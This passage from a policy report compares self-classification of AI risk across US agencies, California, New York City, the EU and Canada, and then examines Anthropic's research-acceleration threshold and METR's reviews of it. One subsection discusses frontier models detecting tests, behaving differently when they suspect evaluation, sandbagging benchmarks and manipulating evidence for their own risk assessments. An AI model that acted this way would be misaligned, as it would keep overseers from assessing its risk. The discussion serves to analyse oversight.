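Law enforcement work accounts for much of the high shares at Justice and Homeland Security. Different readings explain at least some of the inconsistencies within the two departments, such as PATTERN and the split between ICE and the border agency. The incentive is most plausible as an explanation for some of the changes in Homeland Security's July update, such as the license plate tool's return to a pilot, though carelessness could have produced much the same result. The Justice Department's stock sentence is equally ambiguous, because an office could use it either because it was busy or because it was being evasive.

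Commerce looks unready more than evasive. Leaving out the whole column hides harmless uses along with risky ones, and it draws attention.

HHS's classifications are the hardest to explain. Its share was already low in 2024, when it gave a risk label to four of 271 uses, so M-25-21 didn't create the pattern. The missing metrics suggest a weak process, but a weak process should produce some errors in each direction, and none of those four uses stayed in the top class. FedScoop sent the department detailed questions about its process more than once and got no answer. HHS could clear up much of the doubt by publishing how it compared its 89 health and medical uses with OMB's medical category.

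## Self-classification in other AI rules

In January 2025, California reported that its state agencies were using no high-risk automated decision systems. The state's law had a broader definition than the federal rules, but it also left classification to the agencies that run the systems. HHS's count of two high-impact uses may therefore not be due just to a quirk of the federal rules.

### California's count of zero

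California's Assembly Bill 302, a 2023 law, requires the California Department of Technology to inventory the state's high-risk automated decision systems every year. The department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) quotes the definition. To count as high-risk, a system must issue a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, and materially affect people. An agency must also use it to "assist or replace" human judgment in decisions with legal or comparably serious consequences, such as those about housing, education, jobs, credit, health care and criminal justice.

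"Assist" is a much lower bar than OMB's "principal basis". It is close to the test Sorelle Friedler proposed for the federal rules, which is whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a résumé-ranking tool as an example of what agencies should report. But the same page refers officials who need help interpreting the law to their own lawyers.

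The department emailed 204 agencies, and 198 replied. None reported a high-risk system.

Reporters already knew of likely high-risk systems. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that California's corrections department gives most prisoners recidivism scores, partly with a tool called COMPAS. The state's employment department had used fraud scores from Thomson Reuters when it paused 1.1 million unemployment claims over the 2020 holidays, about 600,000 of which later turned out to be legitimate. This doesn't prove that the department still used the scores in 2024, and it refused to say whether it did, saying the answer could help criminals. The evidence on COMPAS is firmer, since the corrections department had used it for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

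Jonathan Porat, California's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that agencies interpret the law for themselves. He said his department didn't know whether or how agencies used an algorithm, even when they had a contract for it: "we rely on those departments to accurately report that information".

Two researchers, Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, requested the records behind the report. They write in CalMatters' *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026) that the state sent them one spreadsheet with the word "no" next to each agency, and no sign that anyone had inquired further. California's agencies gave no reasons, while the Justice Department's stock sentence at least shows which part of the definition the department relied on.

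Some examples that critics cite are weak. Siegel Singh (2026), in *"Going Back to Cali" for AI Governance Lessons*, lists seven publicly known uses that she thinks contradict the report. Besides the fraud scores, they include a chatbot for students applying for financial aid and a tool that helps tax staff answer questions. Neither obviously scores anyone or recommends a decision about them.

### From zero to six

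California's second report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (June 2026), lists six systems in use: three at the corrections department, including COMPAS; two that California State University uses to detect cheating; and the unemployment fraud scores. The legal definition had not changed since the first report.

One of the six is the California Static Risk Assessment, which scores people from 1 to 5 based on their criminal history, age and gender. Anyone who scores 5 is excluded from the state's community reentry programs and placed under "High Control" parole supervision. If the corrections department used the score this way in 2024, it could not justify answering no under any reasonable reading of "assist or replace."

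The employment department described its fraud scores as "one of many factors" but still reported them. Federal agencies have used similar language to argue for a lower risk classification, so the broader definition makes a difference once an agency applies it.

Most of the increase in reported high-risk systems probably came from agencies that answered differently the second time, perhaps because of the press coverage. The California Department of Technology credited the longer list to a more thorough evaluation, including meetings with agencies, KPBS reports. That can't fully explain the increase, because the department says it interviewed the agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Those interviews could remove systems from the list, but they couldn't find one at an agency that answered no. Six agencies did withdraw seven systems, and the department agreed with all of the withdrawals.

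The reasons for the withdrawals vary in quality. The state transportation department explained that two of its tools inform broad research and make no determinations about individuals. The California Science Center said it had disabled the automated features of its system and had no plans to turn them on. Both agencies gave facts that someone could check. The Department of Finance only restated the definition, writing that its bill-analysis tool materially affects no one and produces no simplified output.

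Copeland and Glaberson argue that the second list is still incomplete. They name a system that they say has led to cuts in home care for disabled Californians, and a model that predicts the "risk" of people on Medi-Cal, the state's public health insurance. They don't describe how staff use either one, and they are campaigning for stronger measures than disclosure. But both systems concern health care, which the law names, and nobody has published a reason for omitting them. The law provides no process for verifying an agency's answer and no penalty for a wrong one.

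### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies the same approach to employers. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules limit this to an employer that does one of the following:

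- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including a person's judgment

Suppose one employer weights a tool's score at 40%, and experience and an interview at 30% each. The law applies to that employer, but not to a second one that buys the same tool and weights the score at 30% and the other two at 35% each, even though the score could still decide who gets the job. Applicants can't see the weights, and an employer can change them quickly.

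The study *Null Compliance* (2024) tried to measure how many employers complied. In the fall of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers verified the findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the searches had missed.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
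| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Fewer than one in twenty employers had posted an audit, but the researchers warn against calling the rest violators. An employer without a posted audit may have broken the law, but it may also use no such tool, have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or have put the audit where nobody could find it. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this problem, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many don't, because they don't know how many the law covers. The students also couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs.

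Of the 26 employers that answered the email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Ben Fichter, whose firm has audited hiring tools, said many employers reason that the law doesn't cover their tool because it "doesn't entirely replace human decision-making" (quoted by the state's society of accountants, NYSSCPA, 2024). This is the same as the VA's "support tool" defense, and it is wrong here too, because the law also covers tools that substantially assist decision-making.

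The number of public audits remained low. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private, because applicants who sue for discrimination could use them as evidence. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that *Null Compliance* examined fell below the four-fifths threshold. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. The published audits may therefore make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

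### What state auditors found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mostly on complaints to enforce the law. State auditors tested this by calling the 311 hotline about hiring tools, and DLA Piper reports that three quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had also reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

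Those 17 are possible violations, and several could belong to one company. More importantly, all 32 companies had already posted an audit. The comparison shows that the city checked those audits badly, but it gives no information about employers that wrongly decided the law didn't cover them.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. But a complaint system that loses most of its calls wouldn't produce much evidence. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, citing limited resources.

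Unlike the federal rules, Local Law 144 has fines, of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but they do little when nobody checks whether an employer is covered. One violation that lasted all year could cost $547,500. If an employer has a one in a thousand chance of being caught, the expected fine is about $550, which is probably less than the price of an independent audit.

Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a follow-up audit that found New York City had no complete inventory of the AI tools its own agencies use. The city relied on agencies to report their own systems, and some of its risk assessments were voluntary. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, is supposed to evaluate these tools, but by September the city had announced little beyond a budget for six positions.

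### Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives the first decision to the provider, meaning whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Annex III of the act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, that are high-risk by default. Article 6(3) lets a provider declare that a listed system is not high-risk after all. (The act's duties for the largest general-purpose models are separate.)

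The current wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from a law firm. The system must not pose a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exception applies where the system is intended to do any of these things:

1. perform a narrow procedural task
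2. improve the result of work that a person has already completed
3. detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
4. perform a preparatory task for an assessment that Annex III covers

The fourth condition is the loosest, because a provider could call almost any triage tool preparatory. The act narrows this exception by treating a listed system as high-risk whenever it profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. The tool that ranked 1,000 job applicants in the earlier example would almost certainly fit that definition, so it would be high-risk however carefully officials read the top 100 applications. Under OPM's memo, that reading could move the tool to a lower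 class. A tool that copies names from a form into a database, as HHS's family-separation tool does, is more likely to qualify as performing a narrow procedural task.

A provider that uses the exception must document its assessment before the system goes on the market and give it to national authorities on request. It must also register the system in an EU database. The European Commission proposed dropping this registration in November 2025, but the Council and Parliament kept it in a simplified form after data protection authorities objected, according to Paul, Weiss, another law firm. The amending regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026. It also postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027, so nobody can yet say how often providers will use the exception or how often they will use it wrongly.

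Registration would solve part of New York's problem. A New York employer that decides it is out of scope leaves no record, while a European provider that exempts a listed system has to register it, and authorities can choose which assessments to request. But a provider that decides its system was never in Annex III doesn't use Article 6(3), so the registration and assessment duties don't apply. The same gap exists when federal agencies decide that a use isn't on OMB's list.

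The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on classification by February 2, 2026, but they were still in draft in July. According to Paul, Weiss, the draft calls the exception narrow and would have providers assess an AI agent as a whole instead of exempting it piece by piece. Banning high-risk uses in the terms of service also wouldn't keep a system out of the high-risk class if the vendor's manuals or marketing made those uses foreseeable.

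### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian officials must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment under the government's directive on automated decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, up from 51 and 34 in an earlier version. The answers earn points, and the total determines the system's impact level, so officials don't choose a risk class directly. Higher levels bring stricter requirements.

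Scoring avoids relying so heavily on a single vague question, as the federal rules do. But the department that wants the system still answers the questions, and many of the answers require judgment. Whether scoring makes classifications more consistent is still an open question. The best test would be to have several teams score the same system independently and compare the levels, but nobody seems to have published one.

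A simple calculation suggests that scoring should help with honest disagreement more than with bias. Suppose 20 of the questions each have two defensible answers, worth zero and one point. Officials who pick between them at random will average 10 points on these questions, and about three quarters of them will score within two points of that, because their high and low answers mostly cancel out. An official who always picks the lower answer will score zero, even though every answer is defensible. If the next level starts between that official's score and the average, the system will get a lower level than most of the other officials would have given it.

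The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, warns that scores from tools like Canada's can create risks of their own if they are wrong or misinterpreted, especially when officials have little guidance. The concern is reasonable, but it doesn't show how often Canada's scores are wrong.

Canada publishes the answers to its questionnaire. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that would prioritize a backlog of employment insurance cases, one question asks how the department will keep the system to its stated purpose. The department begins its answer by promising "strict adherence" to the Treasury Board's guidelines, and describes a rigorous approval process. This resembles the US Justice Department's habit of citing its own governance practices. It is only one answer, but it shows that departments can give stock replies even to a long questionnaire.

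The directive also provides for peer review, in which experts examine the assessment and the documents behind it. According to a Government of Canada (2025) guide, the review should validate the content's integrity, technical soundness and ethical considerations. Unlike the scoring formula, a reviewer could ask why an official chose the lower answer 20 times in a row.

### The five systems compared

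| Rules | Who decides | Reasons owed for a lower class | Who checks | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal inventory | The agency that uses the AI | A written justification, but only for purposes on OMB's list | The chief AI officer, who may reopen a decision, and occasional auditors | Stock justifications, unexplained downgrades and missing reviews |
| California | The agency that uses the system | None for answering no; a statement when withdrawing a reported system | The technology department, for systems that agencies report | No systems in the first report, six in use in the second |
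| New York City | The employer | None | A city department, mostly after complaints | 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit |
| EU AI Act | The provider | A documented assessment and registration, for listed uses | National authorities, which can request the assessment | No results before December 2027 |
| Canada | A formula, using the department's answers | The answers themselves | Peer reviewers | No known test of consistency |

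California is the most useful comparison because its definition stayed the same while the count changed. That definition was broader than OMB's or New York's, so replacing "principal basis" with a broader phrase would not by itself stop agencies from leaving out risky systems. Officials in California, New York and Washington mostly checked systems already reported as risky or audits that employers had already posted, and an agency or employer that answered no rarely had to defend its answer.

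## Developers' own risk classification of frontier AI

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, also classify their own systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a safety policy that sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of the company's progress. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had not yet met this threshold. An outside evaluator that had read the confidential version of the report later concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. On November 10, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold.

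### What the rules leave to developers

Many leading developers have voluntary safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which describe the capabilities at which a model requires stronger protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings. The fourth covers AI that automates research or dramatically speeds it up.

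Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who oversees the company's responsible scaling policy, make the final decision on each risk report. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Anthropic needs their approval only if its case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risk from other companies' AI.

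California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 computing operations to publish and follow a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law lets developers choose these thresholds, but it defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

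California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A reasonable statement made in good faith is not a violation, which would probably protect most borderline classifications. Anthropic handles the law's definitions in a separate compliance framework, so a lapse under its own policy is not automatically a breach of the law.

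New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law. An earlier version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports, so it also leaves developers to make the first judgment about a model's risk.

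The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) and by the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from). By this estimate, a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold and well below California's.

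The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. By contrast, M-25-21 lets an agency rebut OMB's presumption on its own, and Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt its own system. The EU duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. Once a model is classified as posing systemic risk, the provider still makes the first assessment of how dangerous it is and which mitigations are enough.

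### The threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic can meet its research threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in its models' overall capabilities.
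2. The rate must be double both what the company would expect without significant AI help and the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations.
3. It must be plausible that automation substantially caused the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
4. If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, or a ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, so a company that made that gain in one year would have doubled its rate.

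These conditions are much more precise than "principal basis", but they still require someone to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without AI assistance, which nobody can observe.

### How the answer changed between August and November

| Date in 2026 | Document | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | The acceleration is less than a factor of 2 |
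| August | The private version | The central estimate is just under 2, and more than 2 is plausible |
| November 2 | First amendment to Anthropic's share-offering document | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's review of the August report | The models of mid-July may plausibly have crossed it |
| November 9 | System card for the Claude Mythos 5.2 model | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
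| November 10 | Second amendment | The company has met it |

The outside evaluator was METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but disagreed about the threshold, which serves as an early warning.

METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic also wrote in the private report that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

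"Less than two" was true of 1.97, but the measurement was too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.3 and was as likely to be too high as too low, there would be about a 46% chance that the true figure exceeded 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate ran high would lower that chance, but readers still needed to know how close the estimate was to 2. The omitted sentence, which said the figure could plausibly exceed 2, contains no obvious research secret, so it is hard to see how leaving it out protected one.

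The August report did warn readers that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold. METR's complaint is therefore that Anthropic made a close call look clearer than it was, and it does not show that the August classification was wrong.

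METR also ran a broader study of Anthropic's pace from August 12 to October 29. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was that AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

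The estimated acceleration also depends on the baseline. If AI was already speeding up research in 2025, METR's comparison period was faster than an unaided one, and the real acceleration is larger. But Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look too large.

METR put AI's share of the acceleration at roughly 80%, with substantial uncertainty. If the pace has doubled, 80% of the increase would bring it to only 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic would therefore fall short of a doubling under a rule that counted only AI's contribution. Its actual rule counts the whole doubling as long as automation plausibly caused a substantial part of it.

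In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra compared METR's findings with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material.

Four days later, Anthropic announced its determination, which it said was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what it had observed from current models. The determination can therefore be consistent with the system card published the day before, which was about a single model.

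It makes sense for developers to consider expectations when classifying a model's risk, because benchmarks lag behind the research that produces the model. A company that waited for benchmark results might apply its safeguards too late. Anthropic acknowledged in its share-offering document that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

But the policy already included "observe or expect" in August. A company whose best estimate was just under two, and whose models kept improving, had some reason to expect two before long. Anthropic's best defense is that it thought the estimate was too high and that a doubling alone isn't enough under the policy. Still, a test based on expectations gives the company considerable freedom over when to declare the threshold met.

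### What outsiders could see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

| Evidence | METR | The public |
|---|---|---|
| August risk report | Private version | Redacted version |
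| Benchmark trend, including unreleased models | Internal data | METR's estimates and their ranges |
| Forecasts for future models | Seen | Redacted |
| Reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up | Seen | Redacted at least in part |
| The unreleased models themselves | Not tested | Not available |

The redacted forecasts matter most for the November determination, because Anthropic based it on what it expects from future models. Zinner points out that the filing omits which models these are, how much acceleration the company expects from them, and when. Readers can't check the forecast that led Anthropic to change its answer.

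Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential details that might help other companies speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is a serious one, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could spread the risk that the threshold covers. For the same reason, the best evidence for this classification will usually be the hardest to publish.

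### Testing the comparison with federal agencies

Developers, like agencies, can leave systems out of their reports. Anthropic's risk reports cover every public model and any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. They cover other internal models only if the company has determined that they could pose risks significantly greater than those it has already reported. The duty to report these models therefore depends on Anthropic's own judgment of their risk, just as an agency's duty to report a use of common commercial AI depends on whether the agency judges that use high-impact.

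An omission can do more damage in developers' own risk classifications than in the federal inventory. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate. The newer internal models make that interpretation much harder to defend. The SBA's omission of its fraud pilot left the inventory missing one entry, whereas METR could have misjudged the whole company's pace of progress if it had not seen the internal models.

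SB 53 closes part of this gap. It requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but those summaries are not public.

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the threshold's wording, even when it includes a number. Anthropic explained in April 2026 that an earlier version could mean either doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. The two measures can differ widely. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said its most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated the acceleration in overall progress at about twofold.

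Cotra shows how both figures could be roughly right. Computing power also drives progress, so if it grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra assumes two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor speeds up, labor has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find, which raises the figure toward ten. Cotra calls this very uncertain, and an emoji poll is weak evidence for it. But under the productivity reading, Anthropic would probably have met its threshold much earlier.

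General-purpose capabilities are as hard for developers to classify as the VA's chat tools were for the department, because some appear only when people use the model, and testing before release can miss them. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on trends and on information from Anthropic.

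METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The report relied partly on a small survey of staff who used the model, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. This gap in support resembles the problem of missing reasons in the federal inventories.

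The comparison with agencies is weakest on downgrades near a deadline, because Anthropic moved itself into the more serious category while preparing to sell shares. However, unlike agencies, a developer can change the definition. Anthropic revised its research threshold on July 8, a week before the date the August report applied to.

Under the new wording, the company would not meet the threshold if progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, and AI kept it at the old rate, AI would have doubled the pace, but the company would still not meet the threshold.

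This change is defensible because the threshold is meant to detect AI accelerating its own progress, and a steady pace is poor evidence of that. Anthropic also published the change with its reasons, which is more than the VA did for its downgrades. Anthropic's board must approve such changes after consulting the trust. Still, it would be better for a company not to revise a threshold a week before measuring itself against it.

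### Safeguards that depend on the company's finding

An agency's minimum practices apply only to uses in the top class, and some of Anthropic's promises work the same way. The company must obtain a full external review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable only if the company itself finds that the model has crossed the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic wrongly concluded that a model fell short, this rule would not require an outside check of that conclusion.

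In its November determination, Anthropic found that it had met the threshold as a company, but not that any current model had crossed it. Read literally, the definition of "highly capable" might therefore still cover no existing model. METR had nonetheless already reviewed the August report, and external review is among the steps Anthropic plans to take once it meets the threshold. Since April, the trust has also been able to demand a review regardless of the classification. Federal agencies' own process has no equivalent safeguard, although inspectors general can investigate the agencies.

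The other consequences of meeting the threshold are fairly loose. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic alignment assessments and better internal testing for ways around its safeguards. It calls the detailed goals in its safety roadmap public goals rather than "hard commitments". It promises to delay development as needed in certain situations, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

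Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe an earlier version that tied capability levels to required protections and included a commitment to pause. Semafor reports that Anthropic replaced the pause trigger with more flexible responses, partly because of competition. This may have made it easier for the company to be candid, since a developer has less reason to deny crossing a threshold if doing so doesn't force it to pause. But the classification then also protects the public less.

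### Models that suspect a test

Developers face a difficulty that agencies mostly don't, because a frontier model can detect signs that it is being tested and respond differently from how it would in real use. A résumé-screening tool scores applicants the same way during an inspection, although the staff who use it might review its output more carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use.

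Good results in particular are weaker evidence when a model treats scenarios as possible tests. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of realistic scenarios, and testers run 20 of them. If the model treats them all as real, the testers have an 88% chance of seeing at least one failure. Now suppose it treats 19 of the 20 as possible tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining scenario can reveal a failure, so the chance of seeing one falls to 10%. To get back to 88%, the testers would need about 400 scenarios, assuming the model still treated one in 20 as real.

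A model that suspects it is being tested is not necessarily dangerous, since it might have behaved just as well in real use. It might even behave worse in tests if it thinks its actions there have no consequences. In either case, testers learn less about how it would behave in real use.

Anthropic accepts that models could affect their own risk classifications by manipulating tests or evidence. In discussing misaligned systems, the company declines to guarantee its own future performance because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". It also warns that, once AI can automate research, models might produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment. Reviewers would then have to consider whether the models had manipulated the evidence.

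The problem affects some thresholds more than others. Judging whether a model would sabotage its developer depends heavily on how it behaves when it believes the opportunity is real. Judgments about the pace of research are less affected because Anthropic can also look at what its staff accomplish with a model. A model could make progress look slower by deliberately doing badly on benchmarks, but hiding the same ability through months of useful work would be harder. The EU's compute threshold avoids the problem because a model's behavior doesn't change how many operations went into training it.

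### Where the comparison breaks down

There are few frontier developers, so outsiders can examine each one closely. METR's study took about 27 person-weeks. Spending that long on each of the 3,166 federal entries outside the top class would take one person more than 1,600 years.

The evaluators are also skilled. METR caught the miscounted survey answer and calculated the 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures, and commentators then compared successive versions of one paragraph in a share-offering document. Few federal classifications get that much scrutiny. Forgetfulness and understaffing, which explain many of the agencies' problems, are less likely at a company that has a senior officer for its safety policy and publishes risk reports every few months.

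But evaluators depend on the developer's permission. Anthropic could decline METR's requests, whereas an inspector general can demand documents from an agency. The terms also vary between reviews. METR (2026) let Anthropic review and edit its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November study, METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. Some developers have since agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors.

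Developers have far more at stake commercially than agencies do, but not all of their incentives favor a lower risk class. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its technology. Companies have a strong reason to disclose material risks to investors, because hiding them can lead to lawsuits. Some investors might also welcome the news that AI is speeding up a company's research. But an admission can invite regulation, and the supporting evidence can help competitors. It is therefore hard to predict whether a developer will favor a higher or lower class, whereas an agency rarely gains anything from a high-impact label.

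The federal record can't show how often developers misclassify their systems, because it reflects a change of rules, uneven staffing and thousands of ordinary tools. The Anthropic case doesn't show that developers generally understate risk either, because it involves only one company, which gave an outsider unusual access and then raised its own classification.

The comparison with federal agencies is stronger for how the rules work than for how often they are broken. A developer that wrongly decides a model is below a threshold can escape the mandatory review that might have exposed the mistake, just as an agency can escape an impact assessment. This is true however skilled the available reviewers are. METR could question the August report because it had access before Anthropic decided that the threshold had been met.

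## Changes that would make self-classification more reliable

METR had private evidence, but people who check federal entries usually start with only the published file. The main reform proposals would add information to that file or have someone other than the system's owner look for what is missing.

| Change | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Likely way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent IDs and saved versions | Downgrades that outsiders can't trace | Small, mostly changes to the file | Retire an entry and list the tool again as new |
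| A published reason for every downgrade | Missing reasons | A few hours per downgrade | Use a stock sentence, or pick the low class from the start |
| Safeguard questions for all presumed-risky uses | Under-classification that hides the evidence against it | Nine more answers per use | Decide that the use was never on OMB's list |
| A trigger based on contribution to the decision | Narrow readings of "principal basis" | Large, if it brings the full safeguards | Call the output background information |
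| Discovery through other records | Omission | Staff time and false leads | Keep the word "AI" out of contracts |
| Random audits of low-class entries | Under-classification that nobody suspects | Expert time on each use | Write the records after selection |
| Protection for staff, and penalties | The incentive to choose the lower class | Less candor | Punish staff on a pretext, or put less in writing |

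### An inventory that keeps its history

The easiest change is to give each AI use an ID that stays the same from year to year. Das and colleagues also want explicit links between entries that agencies rename, merge, split or move, and a log of every question that OMB adds, drops or rewords. Old answers and retired entries would stay visible, with the dates when they applied.

Such a file would show what happened to each of the 79 risky uses from 2024 that the researchers couldn't match. An agency could still report a tool as retired and list it again under a new ID, so the form should include a question about whether the new use replaces an old one.

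Das and colleagues also propose separate codes for an unanswered question, a pending update, a requirement that has ended and an answer that the law protects. At the VA in early 2026, these codes would have separated unfinished paperwork from questions that no longer applied. Clearer class names would also help. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), a third-party rebuild of the 2025 file, notes that searching for "high-impact" overcounts by 110, because the phrase also appears in "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact".

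The same problem could appear in Canada, which plans to replace the first version of its AI register by the end of 2026. Das and colleagues expect the new version to overwrite the old entries unless the government adds permanent IDs and a record of changed fields.

### A reason for every downgrade

OMB could close the loophole for moves to the lowest class by requiring agencies to give a reason whenever they move an AI use out of the top class. Explaining the 44 known downgrades in 2025 would have taken about 88 hours across the government, at two hours each.

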